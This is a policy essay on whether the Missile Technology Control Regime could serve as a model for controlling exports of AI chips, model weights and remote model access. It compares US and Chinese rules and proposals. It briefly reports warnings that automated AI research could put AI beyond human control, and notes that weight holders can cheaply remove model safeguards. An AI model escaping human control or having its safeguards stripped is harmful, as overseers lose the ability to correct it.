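# The Missile Technology Control Regime as a model for controlling AI transfers

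## How the Missile Technology Control Regime works

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement among 35 states that have agreed to limit their exports of missiles, large drones and the technology for building them. The Group of Seven (G7) industrial countries announced it in 1987, when their main worry was missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Since 1992 it has also covered missiles for chemical and biological weapons. Each member uses its own export-licensing office to apply a shared set of rules, the MTCR Guidelines, to a shared list of items, the MTCR Annex. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) use the MTCR as a model for limiting the spread of the most capable AI chips and models.

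The MTCR is a supplier regime, in which states that make a sensitive technology coordinate their national export controls without a treaty. In *Complementary or Competitive?*, Speier, who helped negotiate the MTCR for the United States, points out that such a regime does not reflect any agreement by states without missiles to forgo them. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), by contrast, states without nuclear weapons legally commit not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The MTCR has no inspectors. Some analysts thought it needed an equivalent of the IAEA to make members apply the rules consistently, but Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, judged that such an intrusive agency was never realistic for a voluntary arrangement that governments negotiated in secret.

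Speier believes export controls can still do a good deal against missiles because missiles are hard to build. A missile may contain hundreds of thousands of components, which all have to work together the first time, through heat, vibration and changes of pressure. A supplier can slow a programme by blocking enough of these components, even if others get through.

### Origins and promises

In the late 1970s American officials grew worried about rocket programmes in Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India. All five had civilian nuclear programmes, and Washington suspected they had military ones too. The rocket programmes depended on parts, know-how and manufacturing technology from a small number of mostly industrialised countries, and Bowen says this dependence led the United States to turn to export controls. In a directive issued on 30 November 1982, NSDD-70, the Reagan administration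 told US agencies to restrain the spread of nuclear-capable missiles, control civilian rocket technology just as tightly, and bring in other supplier countries. The United States then held talks with the rest of the G7, and the seven countries had agreed on the outline by 1985. They announced the regime on 16 April 1987. The Soviet Union, then the dominant seller of complete missiles, did not take part, and neither did China.

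The negotiators defined a nuclear-capable missile as one that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. The numbers came from a Pentagon working group that met in June 1983, according to Speier's history of the talks. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a critical paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reprints the relevant extract. The group based the weight on a nuclear-weapons laboratory's estimate that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. It based the distance on a map of Korea, the most compact theatre it could foresee, allowing for launchers well behind the front line and targets well beyond it. The group also proposed an accuracy criterion, which is not in the present definition. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) instead derives the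 300 km from the Soviet Scud missile, but Speier was a participant and his account is more detailed.

According to the MTCR, its members have no legally binding obligations. They are expected to require a licence for every item in the Annex, judge applications by the Guidelines, and abide by decisions made by consensus, including decisions about who may join. No one verifies compliance, and governments take up any questions bilaterally. The regime has no secretariat, so France circulates the papers, and members hold a plenary once a year. Members have not promised to give up their own missiles. Membership does not entitle them to another member's technology, and the Guidelines apply equally to exports to members and non-members.

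Vann Van Diepen led American work on the MTCR for well over a decade. In his foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), he argues that future nonproliferation arrangements are much more likely to be nonbinding coalitions of the willing, like the MTCR, than formal treaties.

### Classifying the item

Suppose a company in a member state wants to sell a foreign army a single-stage rocket with an advertised range of 250 km when carrying a 1,000 kg warhead. The company applies to its government for a licence, and the licensing officer must first find the rocket in the Annex.

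The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) has 82 pages and 20 numbered items, three of them reserved for future use. Items 1 and 2 make up Category I. Item 1 covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can deliver at least 500 kg to at least 300 km, and Item 2 covers their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Both items also include the related production facilities, software and technology. Everything else in the Annex is Category II, including propellants, gyroscopes, test benches, heat-resistant materials, and complete rockets that reach 300 km with a smaller load. A system that contains a Category I part is also Category I, unless the part cannot be separated, removed or duplicated.

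The regime defines "technology" broadly. The term covers blueprints, formulae and algorithms, as well as instruction, training and consulting, so an engineer's advice can need a licence even if nothing physical crosses a border. The controls exempt basic scientific research and information "in the public domain", meaning software or technology made available without restrictions on its further spread.

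At 250 km the rocket looks safely below the Category I line, but the advertised figure does not settle the matter. Governments must take account of the ability to trade range against payload, because a rocket with a lighter load flies further. A simplified calculation shows how much further. A rocket's speed when its fuel runs out is proportional to the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass, and over short distances its range grows with the square of that speed. Let this one carry 2,800 kg of propellant in a body of 700 kg:

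- With the 1,000 kg warhead it weighs 4,500 kg full and 1,700 kg empty, a ratio of 2.65, and flies 250 km.
- With a 500 kg warhead it weighs 4,000 kg full and 1,200 kg empty, a ratio of 3.33.
- The new range is 250 km × (ln 3.33 ÷ ln 2.65)², or about 380 km.

The calculation leaves out air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn, so a real rocket's range would be somewhat different. But the calculated range is so far above 300 km that the rocket still falls in Category I.

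The Annex defines range and payload in ways that block the obvious ways around this. The officer works out the range from the design, assuming full tanks and the trajectory that carries the rocket furthest, and ignores any operational limits. On a missile whose warhead separates in flight, the payload includes the re-entry vehicle, its guidance and any decoys, as well as the explosive. The same reasoning covers small space launchers. A US government handbook, which the MTCR (2017) hosts on its website, gives the example of a launcher for satellites of less than 500 kg, which might still be able to carry more than 500 kg further than 300 km.

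The United States and China argued over this point in the case of China's M-11 missile. CSIS's *DF-11*, an entry in its missile database, gives the M-11 a range of 280 to 300 km and a warhead of 500 to 800 kg. Chinese leaders denied that the missile crossed the threshold. American officials replied that with a smaller warhead it would fly more than 300 km and still carry more than 500 kg. In October 1994 China accepted the American concept of "inherent capability". According to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), this concept covers any missile that could generate enough energy to carry 500 kg over 300 km, whatever range and payload its maker has demonstrated or advertised.

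### Deciding the application

If the rocket is in Category I, the officer applies the "strong presumption to deny" in the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*. The presumption covers such exports "regardless of their purpose", so the army's reasons for wanting the rocket do not lift it. A government may approve the sale "only on rare occasions". It must then obtain binding undertakings from the recipient government and itself take responsibility for ensuring that the rocket is used only for its stated purpose.

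The Guidelines rule out only one export absolutely: "Until further notice, the transfer of Category I production facilities will not be authorised." According to CSIS, the rule is stricter for these facilities because a missile factory helps to create a new supplier. The ban applies only to production facilities as the Annex defines them, meaning equipment and specially designed software integrated into an installation. A single machine tool comes under a different entry.

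Had the company been selling gyroscopes, the application would have fallen in Category II, where the officer has more room. The presumption of denial comes back, however, if the government judges that the buyer intends any listed item, or any missile at all, for delivering weapons of mass destruction. For every item in the Annex the officer weighs the same six factors:

- concerns about the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction
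- the capabilities and aims of the recipient's missile and space programmes
- how much the item could add to a delivery system for such weapons
- the likely end use, including the recipient government's assurances
- any relevant multilateral agreements
- the risk that terrorists get hold of the item.

The Guidelines assign no weights to these factors, so two conscientious governments could reach different decisions about exporting the same gyroscope. However the factors are weighed, if the item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the recipient government must give assurances that it will use the item only for the stated purpose and will not modify, copy or pass it on without the exporting government's consent.

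The decision to license an export remains "the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government" that received the application, under its own law, and the members never vote on it. In the United States, the State Department licenses military goods and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. As of 2006, the Commerce Department required a licence for listed dual-use missile items to every destination except Canada, and it refused any export that it found would contribute materially to missile proliferation.

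If the officer refuses, the government can notify the other members. This protects both the policy and the company that lost the sale, because a rival in another member state could otherwise take the order. The practice is usually called "no undercut", but sources differ on how far it binds other members. The MTCR describes a duty to consult the refusing government before considering an export of the same item. The CSIS paper describes a stronger agreement, in which all members refuse what any one of them has refused, and in 2003 the Commerce Department likewise wrote of a commitment to honour other members' denials. The MTCR's own description is the safer guide, and under it a member that has consulted can still sell.

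### Unlisted goods, outside states and space launchers

No list can name everything that might go into a missile. American officials learned this from exports to Iraq in the 1980s, when the Commerce Department could not legally stop a shipment on missile grounds unless the item was in the Annex. In December 1990 the United States introduced a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item depending on its expected end use or end user. The MTCR's members added a catch-all control to the Guidelines in 2003. An exporter now needs authorisation for unlisted goods if its government has warned it that the goods may be intended for use with a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction. An exporter that knows the goods are intended for such use must, as far as national law allows, notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

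Members encourage states outside the regime to follow the Guidelines voluntarily. Alberque and Wright counted Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as recognised adherents in 2021, while China and Israel had declared their own adherence. Adherents follow the rules but do not take part in the meetings where members revise them.

The Guidelines "are not designed to impede national space programs" or cooperation between them, provided that such programmes could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. This condition removes much of the protection for civilian space programmes, because a space launcher with a warhead and different guidance software can serve as a ballistic missile. Item 1 therefore lists space launch vehicles by name beside ballistic missiles. If the foreign army in the example had been a space agency, its rocket would have faced the same presumption of denial.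 According to Bowen, the United States took about 18 months to persuade its partners on this point. Speier thought the identical treatment "absolutely necessary", since only an unambiguous engineering line could coordinate the decisions of seven governments.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes three sister regimes that apply the supplier approach to other technologies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear-related exports, the Australia Group covers technologies relevant to chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and certain dual-use goods and technologies.

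### What an AI version would have to cover

A supplier regime for AI would need its own annex, and much of what it might list is not hardware. Besides advanced chips, the main candidate is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Because anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, a regime that copied the MTCR's public-domain exemption could leave such models uncontrolled. Members would also have to decide whether to cover remote access, which lets someone use chips or a model over a network without either being transferred. They would also need a threshold comparable to the MTCR's 500 kg payload and 300 km range. One possible measure is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

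## The argument for a supplier regime for AI

No one appears to have published a complete plan for an AI regime modeled on the MTCR, with its own guidelines, annex and strong presumption of denial. Several authors have proposed parts of such a plan, or other ways for states to control the supply of AI.

### Who has proposed what

The most detailed plan is in Belfield's (2025) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that a new international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards.

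Belfield would build up to this in stages. The supplier states would first give each chip a unique identity and log every transfer in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then trace custody from seller to seller, audit sellers at random, and require security features on the chips, possibly including a way to check their location. Exports would depend on the agency's findings only in the last stage. Present export controls assume that someone can check who uses a chip after its sale but do not provide the means, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

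Belfield mentions the MTCR once, in a footnote listing comparable arrangements. His model is the NPT, and the Secure Chips Agreement is closer to that treaty than to the MTCR because a country can earn access. A country that accepts the safeguards and passes inspection may buy the chips, and one that fails can try again. No buyer can earn a Category I missile in this way. American officials once considered a similar bargain for rockets. According to CSIS, a study by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set out two options: help only those countries that agreed to keep their rocket programmes peaceful, or create a regime of export controls. Washington chose the second option, which led to the MTCR.

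Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes controlling where advanced chips go, licensing the data centres that train models and monitoring who trains very capable ones, CyberScoop reports. He would also reward recipients that join with easier access to such models for peaceful use.

Another proposal would extend the Australia Group, one of the MTCR's sister regimes, to cover AI. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) recommends adding large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to the group's remit because they might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. The group's control lists serve as de facto international standards, according to Brockmann's *The Australia Group at 40* (2025), so an entry for language models might also influence states outside the group. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD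 threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) reports that members have at least discussed the subject. But neither Strategist article specifies which models the group should control or how a licensing officer would recognise them.

Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, thinks the MTCR is itself out of date. In *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022), he argues that the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement rest on a 1990s assumption that the major powers would work together to keep technology from a few small "rogue" states. To deal with Russia and China, he would add smaller "sub-regimes" of like-minded states and control exports more by destination than by item. His precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Communist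 bloc from 1949 to 1994. Exports of the most sensitive items needed the unanimous consent of CoCom's members. One of Ford's examples is a group of six suppliers (the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom) controlling exports of semiconductor technology to China, though he does not propose a regime for AI.

The case for copying the MTCR therefore has to draw on authors who mostly wanted something else. It has five premises:

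1. Some transfers of AI technology would give the recipient a dangerous capability.
2. A few states control the supply.
3. Those states share an interest in restraint.
4. They can coordinate informally sooner than they could conclude a treaty.
5. The delay they impose is worth its cost.

### Dangerous capabilities

AI companies have acknowledged that, without adequate safeguards, their frontier models (the most capable of the day) could help novices make biological and chemical weapons (The Strategist, 2025). Shaw, Herzog and Potter, in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), take that worry seriously but consider it too narrow. They think AI could also help technically advanced states overcome obstacles to building a nuclear weapon, although fissile material and precision manufacturing would remain hard to get. They see biology as a different problem because AI may turn biological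 design into "an assisted workflow", especially where laboratories run experiments for remote customers.

Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation specialist, doubted that such worries were enough to move governments. His *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) argued that states act together against a global danger only once they agree on what it is and that it is credible, and that no one had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, a summary of the article, he wants researchers to identify specific pathways to catastrophe before anyone devises controls. Stewart was writing about an inspection agency, but his objection applies equally to a supplier regime, whose members must know what they are trying to prevent.

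The history of the existing regimes largely supports Stewart's argument. Ford recounts that suppliers set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's nuclear test of 1974, and the Australia Group after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. No comparable disaster preceded the MTCR, but its founders agreed that the danger was a missile that could carry a nuclear weapon. Governments can therefore meet Stewart's condition without waiting for a catastrophe.

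By 2026 governments found the danger much more credible, particularly in cybersecurity. On 2 June the US developer Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to European organisations. The project gives selected organisations a model with advanced hacking ability so that they can secure their software. *Access is Not Safety* (Wan, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) describes how Europe lost its access to such a model the same month. Also in June, two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days, which *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes to the US government. In July, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, leading technologists warned that they might be close to automating AI research and that this could put AI beyond human control. In October China proposed export controls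 on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

These events address Stewart's point about credibility but do little to address the one about definition. The United States and China acted separately, and suppliers have not agreed on which danger a regime should address. Hacking ability, help with pathogens and runaway AI research would each need a different entry in an annex. Governments would also need outside help to write those entries. AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but judging it requires weapons experts, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

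A further difficulty, according to Shaw and colleagues, is that arms control treaties limit things states can define and monitor, whereas AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes. They add that the threat depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and what decisions it may shape. A supplier regime avoids part of this problem because its members only have to recognise an item when someone applies to export it, and do not have to count what other countries hold. But the MTCR refuses Category I items whatever their purpose, and such a rule would be hard to justify for a model whose danger depends mainly on its user. Case-by-case licensing, as in Category II, would fit Shaw and colleagues' analysis better.

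Shaw and colleagues propose neither. They helped launch the Asilomar process, which brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities and the AI industry to California in April 2026. The organisers later released seven principles, one of which is that AI developers should contribute to governing risks in advance. The aim is for laboratories, governments and weapons experts to agree on restraint before a company releases a dangerous capability, because restraint is much harder afterwards.

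### Control of the supply

For chips, there is strong evidence that a few states control the supply. According to Belfield, each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Controls would also affect very little of the wider chip trade. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Stockpiling them helps a buyer only briefly, because each generation soon goes out of date.

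Belfield's comparison shows how much power a single government can have over chips. A chipmaker needs every step in the supply chain, so a government that hosts the only supplier of one step can hold up production of the whole chip. Because the comparison is with nuclear goods, it does not show that chips are easier to control than missile parts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) observes that governments can detect and restrict computing power because it is physical, while people can easily copy data and algorithms.

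About 75% of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The United States could therefore cut off a large part of the supply of remote access to AI chips by itself, but China would remain an alternative supplier outside the group of chip-making allies.

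Trained models are much harder to withhold. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* cites DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is cheap to train and easy to run on local hardware. Once a model runs on the user's own machine, its developer can no longer detect misuse or verify the end use.

Even for chips, the argument depends on capable models still needing enormous amounts of training compute. Belfield assumes they will. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and by 2030 a training run could need 10,000 times as much, along with 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He concedes that his plans would be much less compelling if larger models stopped improving, or if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced the need for huge data centres. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation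 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research partly for this reason, but a supplier regime cannot restrict research in the countries it refuses to supply.

### A shared interest

The chip-making states already cooperate to some extent. The United States acted largely alone when it began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but allies joined later. Belfield attributes this cooperation to shared concern about China's capabilities and to the states' alliances with Washington. He expects broader motives to develop. A government that regulates its own AI developers will not want unsafe systems built abroad or its companies undercut by a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven.

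These broader motives would matter most for a regime that includes rivals. Ford points out that the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together during the Cold War because neither wanted more nuclear-armed states. He sees much less common ground on advanced conventional weapons, which major powers have good reason to supply to their friends. AI resembles both kinds of weapon, because a model that helped novices make a pathogen would threaten every government, but AI can also greatly increase a state's power. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives this as the reason the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in AI.

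Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison had argued that Washington and Beijing both had an overriding interest in stopping the spread of models that could cause a global catastrophe. In 2023, The Strategist thought it unlikely that China would help to build a system for this while American export controls were aimed at China. The controls Beijing proposed in October 2026 suggest that it too sees reasons to hold technology back. According to AsiaOne, they would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through application programming interfaces, which let customers use a model remotely. But China's purpose is to protect technology it considers vital to its competition with Washington, and the two countries do not yet have a common policy on transfers to the rest of the world.

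### Speed

Treaties are making little progress. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The NPT's review conference that year ended without an agreed document, and Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators had removed everything about AI from the draft. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a voluntary arrangement like Wassenaar as a starting point where governments cannot yet accept binding rules, but says the arrangement would have to become much stronger.

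An informal regime can still take years to set up. Belfield notes that the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. The MTCR was faster, but its seven founders needed nearly four and a half years to get from Reagan's directive to the announcement. The United Nations brief estimates that the computing power used to train frontier AI has doubled about every six months for a decade. At that rate, computing power would grow more than 400-fold in the time the MTCR's founders took.

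The chip controls of 2022 came into force sooner because one government acted before its partners had agreed. That approach may be a better precedent for speed than the MTCR, although it postpones bringing in other suppliers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, writing about missile know-how, considers the present climate unsuitable for any new export control regime, because such a regime needs trust and a common goal. It would rather use the existing regimes, but acknowledges elsewhere that governments did not design them for an intangible technology that keeps changing, like AI.

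### The value of delay

Supplier controls more often slow a determined buyer than stop one. Ford finds some evidence of success even in how North Korea and Iran get round the controls. They now buy more components just short of the listed specifications, largely because the regimes have made listed items harder to obtain. For AI chips, *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) credits export controls on chipmaking equipment with delaying China's advanced semiconductors. In 2024 Belfield judged that there was relatively little smuggling and that a self-sufficient Chinese supply was years if not decades away. The length of the delay is harder to establish because no one can observe what Chinese chipmakers would have achieved without the controls.

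Controls only postpone the danger unless someone uses the delay to prepare. Project Glasswing shows how such preparation could work in cybersecurity, where defenders who get a powerful model early can repair their software before attackers have anything comparable.

A supplier regime would also burden friendly countries. Belfield expects large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent limits on their access, and he accepts that critics would call the arrangement unfair, as they do the NPT. Controls also encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less computing power. Wan and colleagues cite Europe's experience in June 2026 as a reason to form a multinational AI partnership. The Paris Peace Forum blueprint warns that countries relying on foreign AI risk dependency and coercion, and recommends that mid-sized powers pool their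 computing infrastructure, talent and data to develop their own frontier models. If they did so because the regime refused them access, it would have helped create new suppliers whose cooperation it would then also need.

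## What the controlled item would be: chips, weights or access

A licensing officer can calculate from a rocket's design whether it falls in Category I. The supplier must then ship the rocket, so customs officers may find it on the way, and the buyer has nothing until it arrives. A supplier regime for AI would need a similar item, with a measurable threshold, a visible transfer and a supplier able to withhold it. Chips come closest. Model weights are easy to copy and hard to see in transit, and remote access may not involve transferring a listed item.

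### Chips

According to Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*, AI and nuclear weapons share one useful feature, their dependence on finite physical inputs. For AI, that input is the advanced chip.

Chips are also fairly easy to define. American export rules rate them by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. A manufacturer therefore cannot get a chip under the threshold by advertising only its 16-bit speed, just as a rocket maker cannot get out of Category I by advertising a short range with a heavy warhead.

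One missile can be dangerous but one H100 is not, so a regime would have to control quantities of chips and track them after export. Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite tight American controls.

A buyer can also use chips without importing them. A Chinese company could rent computing time in a Malaysian data centre, upload its training data and download the finished weights.

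The United States moved against this practice in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies a significant amount of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre takes on such a customer after buying the chips, the operator needs a licence. Operators that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days to continue the service.

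The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as a linked whole. It equals about 760 H100s. A rough calculation shows how much training a customer could do just below it:

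- Dividing 12 million TPP by 8 bits gives 1.5 million trillion, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸, operations per second.
- If training makes use of 40% of that capacity, the customer gets 6 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second.
- GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take just over a year.
- A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than five years.

The threshold therefore allows substantial projects but makes frontier training impractically slow, at least for a customer that cannot combine several unlinked data centres.

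Officials rely more on commercial records than on customs inspections to enforce the rule. Chip exporters and data centres must find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. In this respect the rule resembles the MTCR's catch-all control, which depends on what the exporter knows about the end use. But the rule is more lenient than the MTCR's treatment of Category I missiles, which face a strong presumption of denial whatever the purpose of the transfer. BIS, by contrast, reviews applications case by case, and it exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies because it considers them less of a security threat.

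The United States had already relaxed its policy on some direct sales. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Its conditions cap shipments of a product to those destinations at half the amount sold for use in the United States and require the recipient to screen remote users. American chip controls thus now include a good deal of Category II-style licensing, even for China, their main target.

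### Model weights

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. That rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and required licences for the weights of some unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the government never did. The rescission removed the entry for model weights from the American control list.

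China is moving in the opposite direction. The 23 AI technologies in its October 2026 proposal would join a catalogue of technologies whose export China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry prohibit or restrict. Exporters could not sell a prohibited technology abroad at all, and would need a licence for a restricted one. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes the draft's annex, which would restrict a large model that meets any one of three tests:

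- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights
- its capability has reached a "globally leading" level, which a note defines as the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The ministries took comments until 15 November, and these licensing rules would apply only after the ministries formally revise the catalogue. Since 16 October, a separate rule has required a company to register before it transfers ownership of a technology on the draft list to a foreign party, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control while holding it. The company must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence. The Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October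 that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

The compute and size tests can give different answers for the same model. Developers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text on which a model trains. For each token the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. The formula counts only active parameters because many large models use a small part of their weights for any one token. Consider three hypothetical models:

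| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP test | 2 trillion parameter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, partly active | 2 trillion | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not met | Met |
| Smaller, fully active | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Met | Not met |
| Distilled | 70 billion | 70 billion | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not met | Not met |

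The large model uses only 6% of the compute in the threshold, and its developer would have to train it on more than 330 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would still be controlled under the size test. The distilled model would not be controlled under either test. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one so that it acquires some of the larger model's abilities. If the large model in the table generated all 5 trillion training tokens for the distilled one, this would take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if a licensing officer added that and the large model's own training to the distilled model's total, the sum would be 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold.

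The ranking test could still cover a distilled model that was good enough, but a model's rank depends on its competitors. A model in tenth place in March may be fifteenth by June, and would need no licence under this test even if it could still help someone attack a power grid. The MTCR's threshold is fixed, so a Category I missile stays in Category I however many better missiles other countries build. A ranking is also of little use for an unreleased model that no public evaluation has covered.

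The ranking test is better suited to protecting a technological lead. CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Catalogue Revision* (2026) reports that the ministries would remove technologies that were no longer advanced from the list. Other entries concern dangerous uses more directly. According to Xie and Huang's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI.

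None of the three tests measures what a model could do in the wrong hands. The equivalent of a missile's inherent capability would be what the model can do without safeguards because, as Klyman and Piliero note, users who have the weights can remove the safeguards cheaply with a little further training. An officer would need specialist tests of the model with its safeguards removed and could not rely on its public scores.

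#### What existing lists already cover

Some AI models may need a licence under existing control lists, without any new entry. In an analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann explains that a model can count as either software or technology on those lists. Software may be controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology can be controlled only if it is "required" to reach or exceed the performance that makes the item subject to control.

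These tests work best for narrow military models. If an arms manufacturer labels its own images and trains a model on them to guide a listed missile, the data and training choices are evidence of what the model is for. SIPRI observes that many arms manufacturers prepare or commission their own data, which makes classification easier. But a basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it would usually fail the "required" test, even if the finished model needed a licence. A general-purpose chatbot would be hard to classify for the same reason, although an engineer might use it to design the same missile. States also interpret the tests differently.

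SIPRI recommends common guidance and new entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition. It warns that controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. That warning complicates the case for an AI regime, because the models that might help novices make weapons are mostly general-purpose.

#### Seeing and withholding weights

Even when the law is clear, officials may not notice a transfer of weights. The weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so a company can carry them on a portable drive or send them over the internet. SIPRI says authorities have to detect and prove violations through investigations, including specialised audits using digital forensics. A supplier can withhold the weights only while it keeps every copy secure.

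Publication removes that possibility, and the public-domain exemption then usually applies. China's draft similarly exempts technology that developers have already released as open source or described in academic papers. Science and Technology Daily's *Chinese Open-Source Model Reaches a New Height in Parameter Count* (2026) describes one such model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the draft's size threshold, but its weights are already public. A new open-source release would need a licence, but the ministry says it would grant one automatically and almost immediately after the developer applied. The draft would therefore give Beijing a record of these releases but do little to stop them.

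### Access to a hosted model

When someone queries a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's server and the user receives only the model's answers. A control on exports of weights would therefore not normally apply, although the user gets much of the benefit of having the weights.

Under China's draft, according to Xie and Huang, the ministry asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export. So would installing it on the Chinese developer's own cloud servers abroad, though that could qualify for an automatic licence. The draft exempts access through application programming interfaces, apps and websites.

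The US Commerce Department treated access as an export in June 2026, when it required a licence for foreigners to use two hosted American models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says the legal basis for doing so is open to dispute.

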